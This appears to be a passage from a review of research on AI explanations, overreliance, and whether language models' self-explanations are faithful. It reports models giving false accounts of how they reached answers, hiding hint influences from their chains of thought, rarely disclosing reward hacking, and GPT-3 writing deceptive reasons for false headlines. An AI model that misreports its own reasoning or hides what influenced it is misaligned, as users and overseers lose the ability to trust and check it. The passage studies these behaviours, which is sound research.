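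Shorter explanations take up less of the user's time. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) tested explanations designed to be read at a glance on a simulated smartwatch. Their 44 participants watched videos filmed by head-mounted cameras and imagined being the wearer. An AI suggested an action, such as opening a playlist for a run, and they accepted or dismissed it. An explanation in sentences added about 4.6 seconds to the decision, while four short labels for the wearer's goal, activity, location and the object in use added 1.9 seconds.

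The labels also raised acceptance by about seven percentage points compared with no explanation, while the sentences didn't raise it. It isn't clear that this was an improvement, because the AI had low confidence in half of its suggestions and the researchers didn't measure whether people accepted the right ones. A short explanation may save time but still persuade people to accept a bad suggestion.

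### Making answers easier to check

If attention is limited, skipping an explanation can be a reasonable choice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) weigh the effort and benefits of three options: doing the task alone, using the explanation to check the AI's answer, or accepting the answer unchecked. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. Checking becomes attractive when it is much easier than doing the task and a correct answer is worth the effort.

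They argue that in many earlier experiments, checking the AI's answer took about as much work as doing the task. For example, reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a comprehension question can take as much effort as reading the passage. People lose little by skipping such an explanation, so it's unsurprising that the explanations didn't reduce overreliance.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account with mazes, in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with the help of a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a line showing the AI's path. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

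In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, people accepted wrong answers about as often with the line as without it. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are tiring to solve alone, the line made them accept fewer wrong answers. The researchers had expected the line to help in the medium-sized mazes too.

In the other studies, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. A line on the maze is easier to check than written directions such as "left, up, right", which the reader has to trace square by square. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more money for correct ones. In the final study, they valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to follow or the mazes were harder.

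Mazes are an unusually favourable case, because a path through a wall proves the answer is wrong. Few explanations in medicine contain such an obvious contradiction. A physician who reads that blood pressure and age counted most towards a dose of noradrenaline can't tell whether the dose is safe. She still has to work out a suitable dose herself, so the explanation has added to her work. Designers should look for explanations that expose wrong answers, but many tasks may not have any.

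### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Medicine already does this with checklists and compulsory pauses, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less.

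In one version, people answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation, and could then change their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Two ordinary versions showed everything at once. The table gives the results for the first half of the task, finding the ingredient to replace.

| Version | Correct on all meals | Correct when the AI was wrong | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong |
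|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people still did much worse on these meals than those who had no AI. It also made almost no difference to accuracy across all the meals, so people must have lost some of the benefit of the AI's correct suggestions while resisting its wrong ones. This is worthwhile if the AI's errors are much more harmful than the errors people make by ignoring it, as they might be with drug doses.

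People found the forcing versions more complex than the ordinary ones. People who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, so a company that chose its design by customer ratings might choose the less safe one.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised these people's success on the whole task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, from 2% to 11%. Success among the others rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to replace, so the evidence that forcing helps one group more is mixed.

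The three forcing versions didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no special support to making people decide first. It also can't show that people read the explanations more carefully, because every version with an AI included an explanation. People may have done better only because they spent more time thinking about the meal.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice has a drawback, since people can become attached to their answers. In the Bremen study, where everyone decided first, people who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to change it. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they kept their answer about half the time. The intensive-care physicians also chose a dose before they saw the AI's, and this didn't clearly lead them to study the explanations of unsafe advice. A compulsory 30-second wait would be a further drawback in intensive care, where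 a patient's condition can change quickly.

### Showing the details in steps

Progressive disclosure means giving people a simple explanation first and more detail later or on request. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) proposed it for AI after testing a program that judges the mood of a piece of writing. One version showed only a gauge, which moved between negative and positive as people typed. The other also coloured each word according to its effect on the gauge.

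Before using the program, the 74 participants expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate. After trying both versions, they split evenly over which one they would use again. Thirteen complained that the colours were distracting, although scores on a standard questionnaire showed no difference in mental workload.

Some people also preferred the gauge because they misunderstood it. About a quarter of those who chose it believed it took the whole text into account, but both versions used the same model, which scored individual words. The colours showed apparent mistakes, such as marking "isolated" as unimportant in a sad story, while the gauge hid them.

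Springer and Whittaker suggest that hiding such mistakes at first may help people form a simple idea of how a system works, which they can refine when they want to know more. This might be fine for a mood diary, but a physician who sees only a simple summary of a drug recommendation may act on it before she reaches the detail that shows it's wrong. The researchers interviewed another 12 students, some of whom saw the coloured words only on request, but didn't test whether revealing detail in steps helps people catch errors.

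The smartwatch experiment included a more automatic form of this remedy, in which the labels appeared by themselves only when the AI had low confidence in its suggestion. Otherwise, people had to press a button to see them. This should save attention for the cases that need it, but people were less satisfied with the AI's suggestions than when the labels were always visible, and 30 of the 44 participants disliked the extra effort. Although Wang and colleagues were trying to reduce effort, Buçinca and colleagues used a similar button to add it, because the effort that annoys people may be what makes them think. The design would also hide the explanation when the AI was confident but wrong, which is when people need it.

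Wang's thesis recommends layers of optional detail because people differ in how much they know about AI. In an experiment with a news recommender, explanations improved understanding among people with more knowledge and skill, but had little effect on the others. Layers could keep the first explanation simple enough for everyone, but those who already understand the most may well be the ones who open the next layer.

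### Explanations that point back to the evidence

An explanation can also show people where to find evidence for or against the AI's answer. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tested this with 56 doctors and medical students, who judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. An AI gave the wrong answer for six of the X-rays.

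Half the participants could open a card that named a part of the X-ray to inspect and a sign to look for, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The card contained no heat map, confidence score or second diagnosis, so people had to return to the X-ray to use it.

When the AI was wrong, participants with the card looked back and forth between its answer and the X-ray an average of 8.52 times per case, compared with 6.04 times for those without. They also looked at the X-ray for longer, 5.12 seconds instead of 4.26. The share of their time spent on the X-ray didn't change, which implies they took about a fifth longer over each decision. The shift planners had looked less at the plan when given explanations, whereas these participants took extra time and looked more at the X-ray.

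It isn't clear that the extra looking improved participants' diagnoses. Those with the card rejected 56.5% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 51.2% for those without it, a difference of about nine rejections in 168 decisions. Han and colleagues don't treat this as evidence of better diagnosis, and they point out that people may look back and forth because they are uncertain.

The cards added only about a second per X-ray, which would be worthwhile if larger studies showed that they catch errors. A similar card in intensive care could prompt a physician to check the latest trend in blood pressure before accepting a high dose of noradrenaline. The trend would be on the patient's monitor, which the physicians in the simulation already looked at more, relative to its size, than anything else in the room.

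## People who learned from wrong explanations

Reading an explanation doesn't help people if they learn something false from it. This can happen because the explanation is wrong, because the reader takes a true explanation to mean more than it does, or because someone chose or wrote the explanation to persuade the reader. In each case, researchers have to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's answer, which can inform or mislead people by itself.

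### Correct answers with wrong reasons

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) gave people correct answers from an AI with wrong explanations. Their 160 American participants sorted photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian, three styles that are easy to confuse. Everyone read a short description of each style and sorted six photographs alone. They then sorted 12 more, most of them with an AI's help, and another six alone.

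The researchers randomly assigned 40 people to each of four kinds of help. The language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the researchers checked that its answers were always correct. The wrong explanations mentioned visible parts of the building but gave reasons that belonged to a different style. For example, an Art Nouveau building might have the correct label but come with reasons for calling it Art Deco.

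| Help with the 12 photographs | Correct with help | Correct alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While they had the AI's help, people given wrong explanations scored 6.5 points lower than people given correct ones, a statistically significant difference. The AI was always right, so every mistake came from someone overruling it.

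Spitzer and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that wrong explanations also damaged people's ability to do the task alone. On the last test, people given wrong explanations scored 63.3% and people given correct ones scored 72.5%, but this gap could be due to chance. Most of it also existed before anyone saw an explanation, when the group with correct explanations was about 7 points ahead. From the first test to the last, that group improved by 13.7 points and the group with wrong explanations by 11.2. People with wrong explanations still learned to recognise the styles, perhaps just from seeing 12 buildings with the right labels.

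The researchers also point out that accuracy in the wrong-explanation group fell by 23 points once the AI was gone. This drop doesn't measure lost knowledge, because some fall is inevitable when people can no longer copy a correct answer. Accuracy fell by almost as much among people who had seen only the AI's answers.

The clearest harm appeared when participants described each style in their own words. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. People who had read wrong explanations scored significantly lower than people who had seen only answers, but not significantly lower than the other two groups. Some had apparently learned to give the right answer for the wrong reason, which might not matter until they came across an unusual building or had to teach someone else.

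The incorrect explanations in this experiment were wrong about architecture, whether or not they were faithful to how GPT-4o recognised the buildings. Even the correct ones may not have been faithful. A faithful explanation can also teach people a bad rule, such as telling wolves from huskies by the background.

### Logic puzzles with irrelevant reasons

Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Explanations considered harmful*, found a larger effect in a much smaller study. They gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 logic puzzles and a simulated ChatGPT that answered 13 of them correctly. Seven of the correct answers came with good explanations and six with irrelevant ones. In one puzzle, the AI correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out, but its explanation was that the other words were colours, when they were all names of flowers.

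The students did significantly better on the puzzles with good explanations, even though the puzzles with irrelevant explanations were easier. They were about equally confident in both cases. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that satisfaction with the explanation kept the students from noticing whether the answer was correct. This is hard to reconcile with the errors, because a student who accepted the AI's answer would have been right. Those who went wrong must have rejected it, either because the reason looked suspicious or because it led them to a different answer.

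The study found that weaker students suffered more from irrelevant explanations. But the researchers identified the weaker students by their accuracy in the same experiment, so the comparison is partly circular. No group saw answers without explanations, so the experiment shows that irrelevant explanations were worse than good ones, but not that they were worse than no explanation.

### Reading too much into a true explanation

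Ben misread a true explanation when he subtracted a SHAP value from his risk to predict what would happen if he paid down his debt. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested how common such mistakes are by showing 200 people in Britain explanations of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease. The models were simple enough to guarantee that every explanation was faithful, so any misunderstanding came from how participants read the explanations.

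Each person saw four explanations: a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall, a map of how the prediction changed as two measurements varied, a counterfactual, and the model itself. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart showed whether glucose was the most important measurement, but not whether a higher insulin level would raise the predicted risk.

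People judged the first kind of statement correctly 85% of the time for the map, 68% for the bar chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. They did worse at recognising what an explanation left open. They did best with the counterfactual, but even then only 39% correctly answered "cannot infer". A measurement can matter a great deal without appearing in a counterfactual, yet many people assumed that the measurements it mentioned were the most important ones.

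For two of the four explanations, the bar chart and the model, people who misread them were significantly more confident in their answers than people who recognised the limits. The difference was not significant for the map or the counterfactual. Unsure people may have chosen "cannot infer", the correct answer, as a safe option, which would make correct answers look less confident, though the least confident quarter of participants chose it only slightly more often than average.

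Xuan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to read too much into explanations that are easy to understand. The evidence for this rule is limited. People found the counterfactual hard to understand and were less likely to read too much into it, which fits the rule. The model itself doesn't fit well, because it was the hardest to understand, yet people weren't significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the map or the bar chart.

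### Reasons written or chosen to persuade

A language model can write reasons for a false claim as easily as for a true one. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3, an early language model, complete sentences such as "This is true because…" for true and false news headlines, then selected the best results. These were arguments about the news and were not intended to describe how the model worked.

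The experiment's 589 participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then received feedback from the AI and could change their ratings. Some saw only the AI's verdict of true or false, while others also saw its reasons. The averages below come from the researchers' statistical model.

| Feedback | Rating of false headlines | Rating of true headlines |
|---|---|---|
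| Honest verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest verdict with reasons | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive verdict with reasons | 2.64 | 2.36 |

A deceptive verdict alone raised people's belief in false headlines by 0.7 points and lowered their belief in true ones by 1.0. Adding deceptive reasons moved belief about a quarter of a point further in the wrong direction. When another 610 people judged trivia instead of headlines, deceptive reasons had no significant effect beyond that of the verdict.

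Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They hadn't planned this comparison, and the deceptive explanations may simply have had more opportunity to change ratings, because honest feedback that agrees with what people already believe gives them little reason to change theirs.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were no better protected from deceptive reasons and may have been more vulnerable to them. Deceptive explanations of false headlines were less convincing when their reasons wouldn't have supported the conclusion even if true. But a reader can catch a valid argument from false premises only by knowing or looking up the facts.

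An explanation can also mislead without containing a false statement. In a study reported in *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025), 50 people chose routes on maps marked with travel times. An AI then recommended a route that suited its own purposes and was usually slower. A real system might do this if, for example, a shopkeeper paid to have drivers sent past the shop.

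One version of the AI compared its route only with even slower ones. Another described traffic lights and road layouts at length, accurately but without giving a reason to take its route. Each of these changed people's choices more than 43% of the time, compared with 18% for flattery and 15% for formulas about speed and distance. Of the 50 participants, 44 changed their route at least once, and 44 said they would install one of the AIs in their car.

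The researchers then tested a version that gave no explicit explanation and listed the routes by speed. It still recommended the wrong route, but it succeeded only 10.7% of the time. The list also made it obvious that other routes were faster, so the missing explanation doesn't account for the whole difference. People may have assumed that the other versions accounted for traffic that the map didn't show. Selective comparison is still a realistic danger, because anyone who writes a counterfactual or picks a reference applicant for SHAP has to choose what to compare.

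### Fluent text about attributions

Language models can also turn attribution charts into prose, and people who read such text say they better understand the model being explained. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text helps with any task. The judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the language models that had also written the explanations, and the study had no human participants.

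The written explanations described SHAP values for a program that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. Across five experiments and 2,730 judgements, they never made the judges more accurate, but they did make them more confident. A comparison with uninformative text suggested that the mere presence of text raised their confidence. With the explanations, the judges also seemed worse at noticing when unusual data made a forecast unreliable.

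In the first experiment, the judges estimated the size of each forecast's error by choosing one of four ranges. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the program's general accuracy figures, and 39.2% when they also had the text. Their confidence rose slightly with the text, but the rise could be due to chance. This task gave the text little opportunity to help, because one range was correct for 29 of the 60 weeks and a judge that always chose it would have been right 48% of the time.

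The text described numbers that the judges already had, so it couldn't have added much information. A language model can read a table of SHAP values without help, but many people can't, and the text is meant for them. Lukassen and colleagues give good reason to doubt that an explanation is useful just because it gets high marks for clear writing. They didn't test whether the same text would help people or falsely reassure them.

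### Telling people what an explanation leaves out

To keep people from reading too much into an explanation, Xuan and colleagues (2024) suggested adding a second one that fills the most likely gap. They doubted that telling people what the first explanation doesn't cover would be enough, partly because an explanation leaves out too many things to list.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, first tried this idea in interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning. They saw three explanations of why an AI gave a low score to someone's application for a higher credit-card limit: SHAP values, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one fact about the applicant changed and the others stayed the same.

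When an explanation didn't answer a question, the participants usually made up a rule for getting an answer from it. All nine judged how important a fact was from the shape of its curve. Four assumed that the applicant should increase any fact that had a negative SHAP value. Like Ben, they thought a SHAP value showed what changing the fact would do.

Seeing all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these mistakes. People stuck with a favourite explanation and either took the others as confirmation or ignored them. A chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate explanation didn't reliably help either, because it never told people why their original reading was wrong.

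The researchers therefore built a chatbot that does both. If someone asks whether a steep curve means that a fact was important, it replies that the curve can't show this, gives the reason, and presents an explanation that can. Ordinary programs calculate the explanations, and the language model relies on written notes about the limits of each type of explanation, so it has less opportunity to invent an answer.

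In an online experiment, 316 people studied either SHAP values or curves for two applicants. One group had only the explanation and a brief note about what it showed. A second group could ask a chatbot that stated the relevant limits, and a third had the full guide. The two chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each applicant. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

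| Correct answers | Explanation and note | Limits stated | Full guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| SHAP values, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

Stating the limits helped more than the earlier doubts suggested, but people still made many errors. For SHAP values, the figures imply that people recognised about 37% of the unanswerable questions with the note, 50% when the chatbot stated the limits and 73% with the full guide. On the answerable questions, people did no better with the full guide than with statements of the limits.

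Scores on the answerable questions rose, so the chatbots didn't simply teach people to answer "cannot tell" more often, which would have lowered those scores. Extra time is a more serious concern, because people with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study than people without one. But time can't explain why the full guide worked better than statements of the limits, since those two groups took almost equally long.

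The experiment tested people straight after they used the chatbot, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Participants also had to ask questions, while the intensive-care physicians and shift planners might never have opened a chat. The guide is designed to correct misreadings of an accurate explanation, so it would not have helped the people who received false reasons for calling a building Art Nouveau.

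### Whether to show no explanation

Cabitza and colleagues recommend that an AI give no explanation unless it is highly confident in its answer. This might stop a persuasive explanation from making a wrong answer look right. But it wouldn't have prevented the problem in their own puzzles, where irrelevant explanations accompanied correct answers. Confidence in an answer also doesn't measure the quality of the reasons for it. The smartwatch experiment used the opposite rule, showing explanations automatically only when confidence was low.

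In the buildings experiment, correct explanations raised accuracy with help by 4.6 points over answers alone, and wrong ones lowered it by 1.9. If these effects averaged out, explanations would improve accuracy with help unless more than about 70% of them were wrong. This estimate is very uncertain because the 1.9-point drop could be due to chance, and nobody in the experiment saw a mix of correct and wrong explanations. Explanations look worse if the aim is to learn, since people who saw only answers described the styles at least as well as those who saw correct explanations.

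The calculation also leaves out the main reason for giving explanations, that the AI may be wrong. *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024) found that users rated answers without explanations as the most useful, even when the answers were flawed. The researchers suggest that explanations either cluttered the answers or made people more critical of them. If people became more critical, the lower ratings for flawed answers were a benefit.

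Withholding an explanation doesn't stop people from inventing one. The interview participants filled gaps with rules of their own, and someone given only an answer has a larger gap to fill. A hospital could reasonably hide an unchecked explanation from a busy manager who can't test it, but it would still need to produce the explanation and have someone test it. Otherwise, the hospital might never discover that the software had dropped half of April's CV.

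## Language models that explain their own answers

Users can ask a language model why it gave an answer and get a readable reply without a separate program such as SHAP. Although the model seems like the best possible source, it can give a good explanation of how to reach an answer without reporting how it actually reached it, even for simple addition.

### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

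Schools teach this method, but the researchers found that the model had used two other routes in parallel. One route estimated the sum by adding roughly 36 and roughly 60, which gave a total near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits. The model has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The explanation is partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the model didn't carry the 1. In the school method, the 1 from 15 moves into the tens column. In the model, the last-digit route keeps only the 5, and the 9 in 95 comes from the rough estimate. A user who believed the explanation might expect the model to add very long numbers reliably, since carrying works for numbers of any length. It is much less obvious that a rough estimate and a last digit would be enough.

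To find these routes, Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable approximation of the model and looked for components with recognisable roles. They then altered some of these components in the real model to see if its output changed as expected. In one test, the model had to add 36 to 1959 to complete the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. When the researchers replaced the component for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

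Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. The evidence that the two routes exist is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model did nothing like carrying elsewhere.

### Learning to justify without learning to report

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. This writing contains many explanations of addition, most of which describe carrying, so the model will tend to describe carrying too. Those explanations describe how people add, and nothing in the training compares the model's explanation with its own computation.

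When a language model learns to add, any internal method that gets sums right will improve its predictions, whether or not a person would use that method. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that learning to do something and learning to explain it are different processes, so a model can have a skill without any insight into how the skill works.

Later training, in which people or programs rate the model's replies, doesn't easily fix this, because a rater who can't see the model's computation may well prefer a false explanation, such as "I carried the 1", to a true one.

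Models sometimes report their reasoning accurately. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plainer account of the same research, describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64. The model wrote that it was calculating the square root of 64 as a step, and the researchers found that step in its internal computation. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. If the user suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that led to that answer. A reader who saw only the text would have trouble telling these cases apart.

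### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 after it had already answered, so the description can't have influenced the answer. Many models also write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text so far, including the model's own earlier output. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, it could have used the carried 1 to work out the answer.

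A chain of thought comes before the decision, so it isn't strictly a post-hoc explanation, but people read it as an explanation. It is also useful for safety. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that checking a model's chain of thought for misbehaviour can work far better than checking only its actions and answers.

But a model may write steps and then not rely on them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded them, and checked whether the model's answer changed. How much the answer depended on the chain varied a lot between tasks. If a model gives the same answer after someone puts a mistake into a crucial step, it probably didn't rely on that step.

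### The hint test

Researchers can't usually trace a model's computation as Lindsey and colleagues did, so they often introduce an influence themselves and check whether the model reports it. In a careful version described in *CRoS* (2026), researchers collect questions that a model answers correctly, then ask each one again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch. Another language model then judges whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence.

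The score is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint. If 40 of 100 answers switch and 10 of their chains of thought acknowledge the hint, the score is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because there was no influence to report.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models would follow an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or a pattern in the position of the correct answers, without mentioning either in their chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this kind of test on reasoning models, which receive extra training in working through problems at length. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness. When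 models were trained further to exploit hints for reward, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

### Twelve newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, several released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with and without hints towards a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model changed its answer to the one in a written hint. A language model acting as judge found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and bigger models didn't reliably acknowledge hints more often.

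| Hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| An automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

Young concludes that models are least likely to mention the influence of social pressure and most likely to mention the influence of hints that involve breaking rules. This would be a problem for ordinary users, who often include their own or someone else's opinion in a prompt but rarely include stolen answers. For example, a hiring manager might give a language model some CVs and add that a colleague wasn't impressed by April. If the remark lowered April's rank, the model's explanation might still mention only her experience.

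However, the pattern depends on how the chains are judged. Young also used a second procedure, which first searched each chain for words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. Under this procedure, hints from the professor had the highest acknowledgement rate, 97.3%, instead of the second lowest. This is probably because the word search accepted any mention of the professor, while the first judge looked for an admission that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

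It is also unclear whether models have become more open since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was probably more lenient, and the model may have changed in between. Some switches to the hinted answer may also have been coincidental. With four options, a model that changed its answer for an unrelated reason would often pick the hinted one by chance, and would then have no influence to acknowledge. *CRoS* reduces this problem by using questions without answer options.

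Young's most important result for users is that hints came up in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers, by a rough word count. OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains and none of its answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the questions asked for exactly one option, so the models had little reason to write more. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer would usually not learn of the hint.

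### People predicting a model's answers

A hint test shows whether an explanation leaves out one influence, but not whether the rest of the explanation is useful. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) consider an explanation useful if it helps people predict how the model will answer an altered question.

The 28 participants were volunteer students, most of whom used language models often. They saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up. In one case, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars couldn't replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up was whether they could if they were modified to match the pins' size, shape and weight. Participants predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and later with it. Some explanations were chains of thought and others were reasons given after the answer.

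| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Hong and Roth's data on people barely support their conclusion that self-explanations help people predict what the model will do. They report no significance test for the two-point gain, which could well be due to chance. The explanations also always came in the second phase, so practice may have helped. Confidence rose much more, which looks like the illusion of understanding that other kinds of explanation produce.

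The participants' comments suggest that people did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the follow-up, and had more trouble when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that turned out not to affect GPT-4's answer. On follow-ups that reversed an assumption in the original question, like the one about the Oscars, people were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

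The published results for people combine chains of thought with reasons given after the answer. Hong and Roth compared the two only when language models made the predictions. With GPT-3.5 as the predictor, chains of thought raised accuracy by an average of 30.2 percentage points, and reasons given afterwards raised it by 31.5. With the stronger GPT-4.1, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. Writing the reasons first therefore did not help, at least for the older models whose answers the study used.

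These gains aren't comparable to the much smaller one for people, because the language models could decline to predict, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no. In one typical comparison, explanations raised GPT-4.1's overall accuracy from 66.0% to 80.9%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%, so the explanations mainly led it to attempt more questions. Language models were also poor substitutes for the participants, since their predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time.

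### The case for self-explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that self-explanations contain real information in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, a model read a description of a patient, decided whether the patient had heart disease and explained its decision. Five other language models then predicted its decision about another patient from the same dataset who differed in one or two facts, such as age. They did this once with the explanation and once without it. Other tasks covered topics such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas.

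The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. A gain of 100% means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made the predictors less accurate on average.

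Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors, with gains from 11% to 37%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points. The conclusion was the same when the predictors saw chains of thought instead of the explanations meant for users.

However, most of this benefit doesn't depend on a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, so the replacements were about nine-tenths as useful as the models' own explanations. For the other families, the gain fell by even less. The replacements may work so well because the models have learned similar rules for judging patients. The models' own explanations still have a small but consistent advantage, which suggests that models have some information about themselves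 that other models lack.

Despite these averages, for 5% to 15% of the explanations, all five predictors were wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Across the 18 models, explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, and most useful for diabetes, with 43%.

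Some of the failures occur because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, not because its explanations are flawed. For one model, the researchers calculated that this randomness alone would limit the gain to about 78%. The model's actual gain was 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

### Weighing the two kinds of test

Mayne and colleagues think hint tests are becoming obsolete because hints no longer change the best models' answers, so there is no influence to disclose. They may be right about those models, but hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, on average, from the recent models that Young tested.

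The results of the two tests are compatible. Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease partly because of his chest pain and partly because his doctor suggested it. An explanation that mentions only the chest pain would help someone predict the model's decision about the next patient, so it would do well in the prediction test. It would fail the hint test because it leaves out the doctor's suggestion. The patient descriptions in the prediction test contained no such suggestions, so no explanation scored worse for omitting one.

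Self-explanations may be more reliable when the user can check them directly. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own decision about it would change, by giving the edited text back to the same model. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Young found no such trend with hints, and Mayne and colleagues found one only among some smaller models. Models may get better at finding such edits as their general ability improves, while whether they admit to an awkward influence depends more on training.

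### Reasoning that stays out of sight

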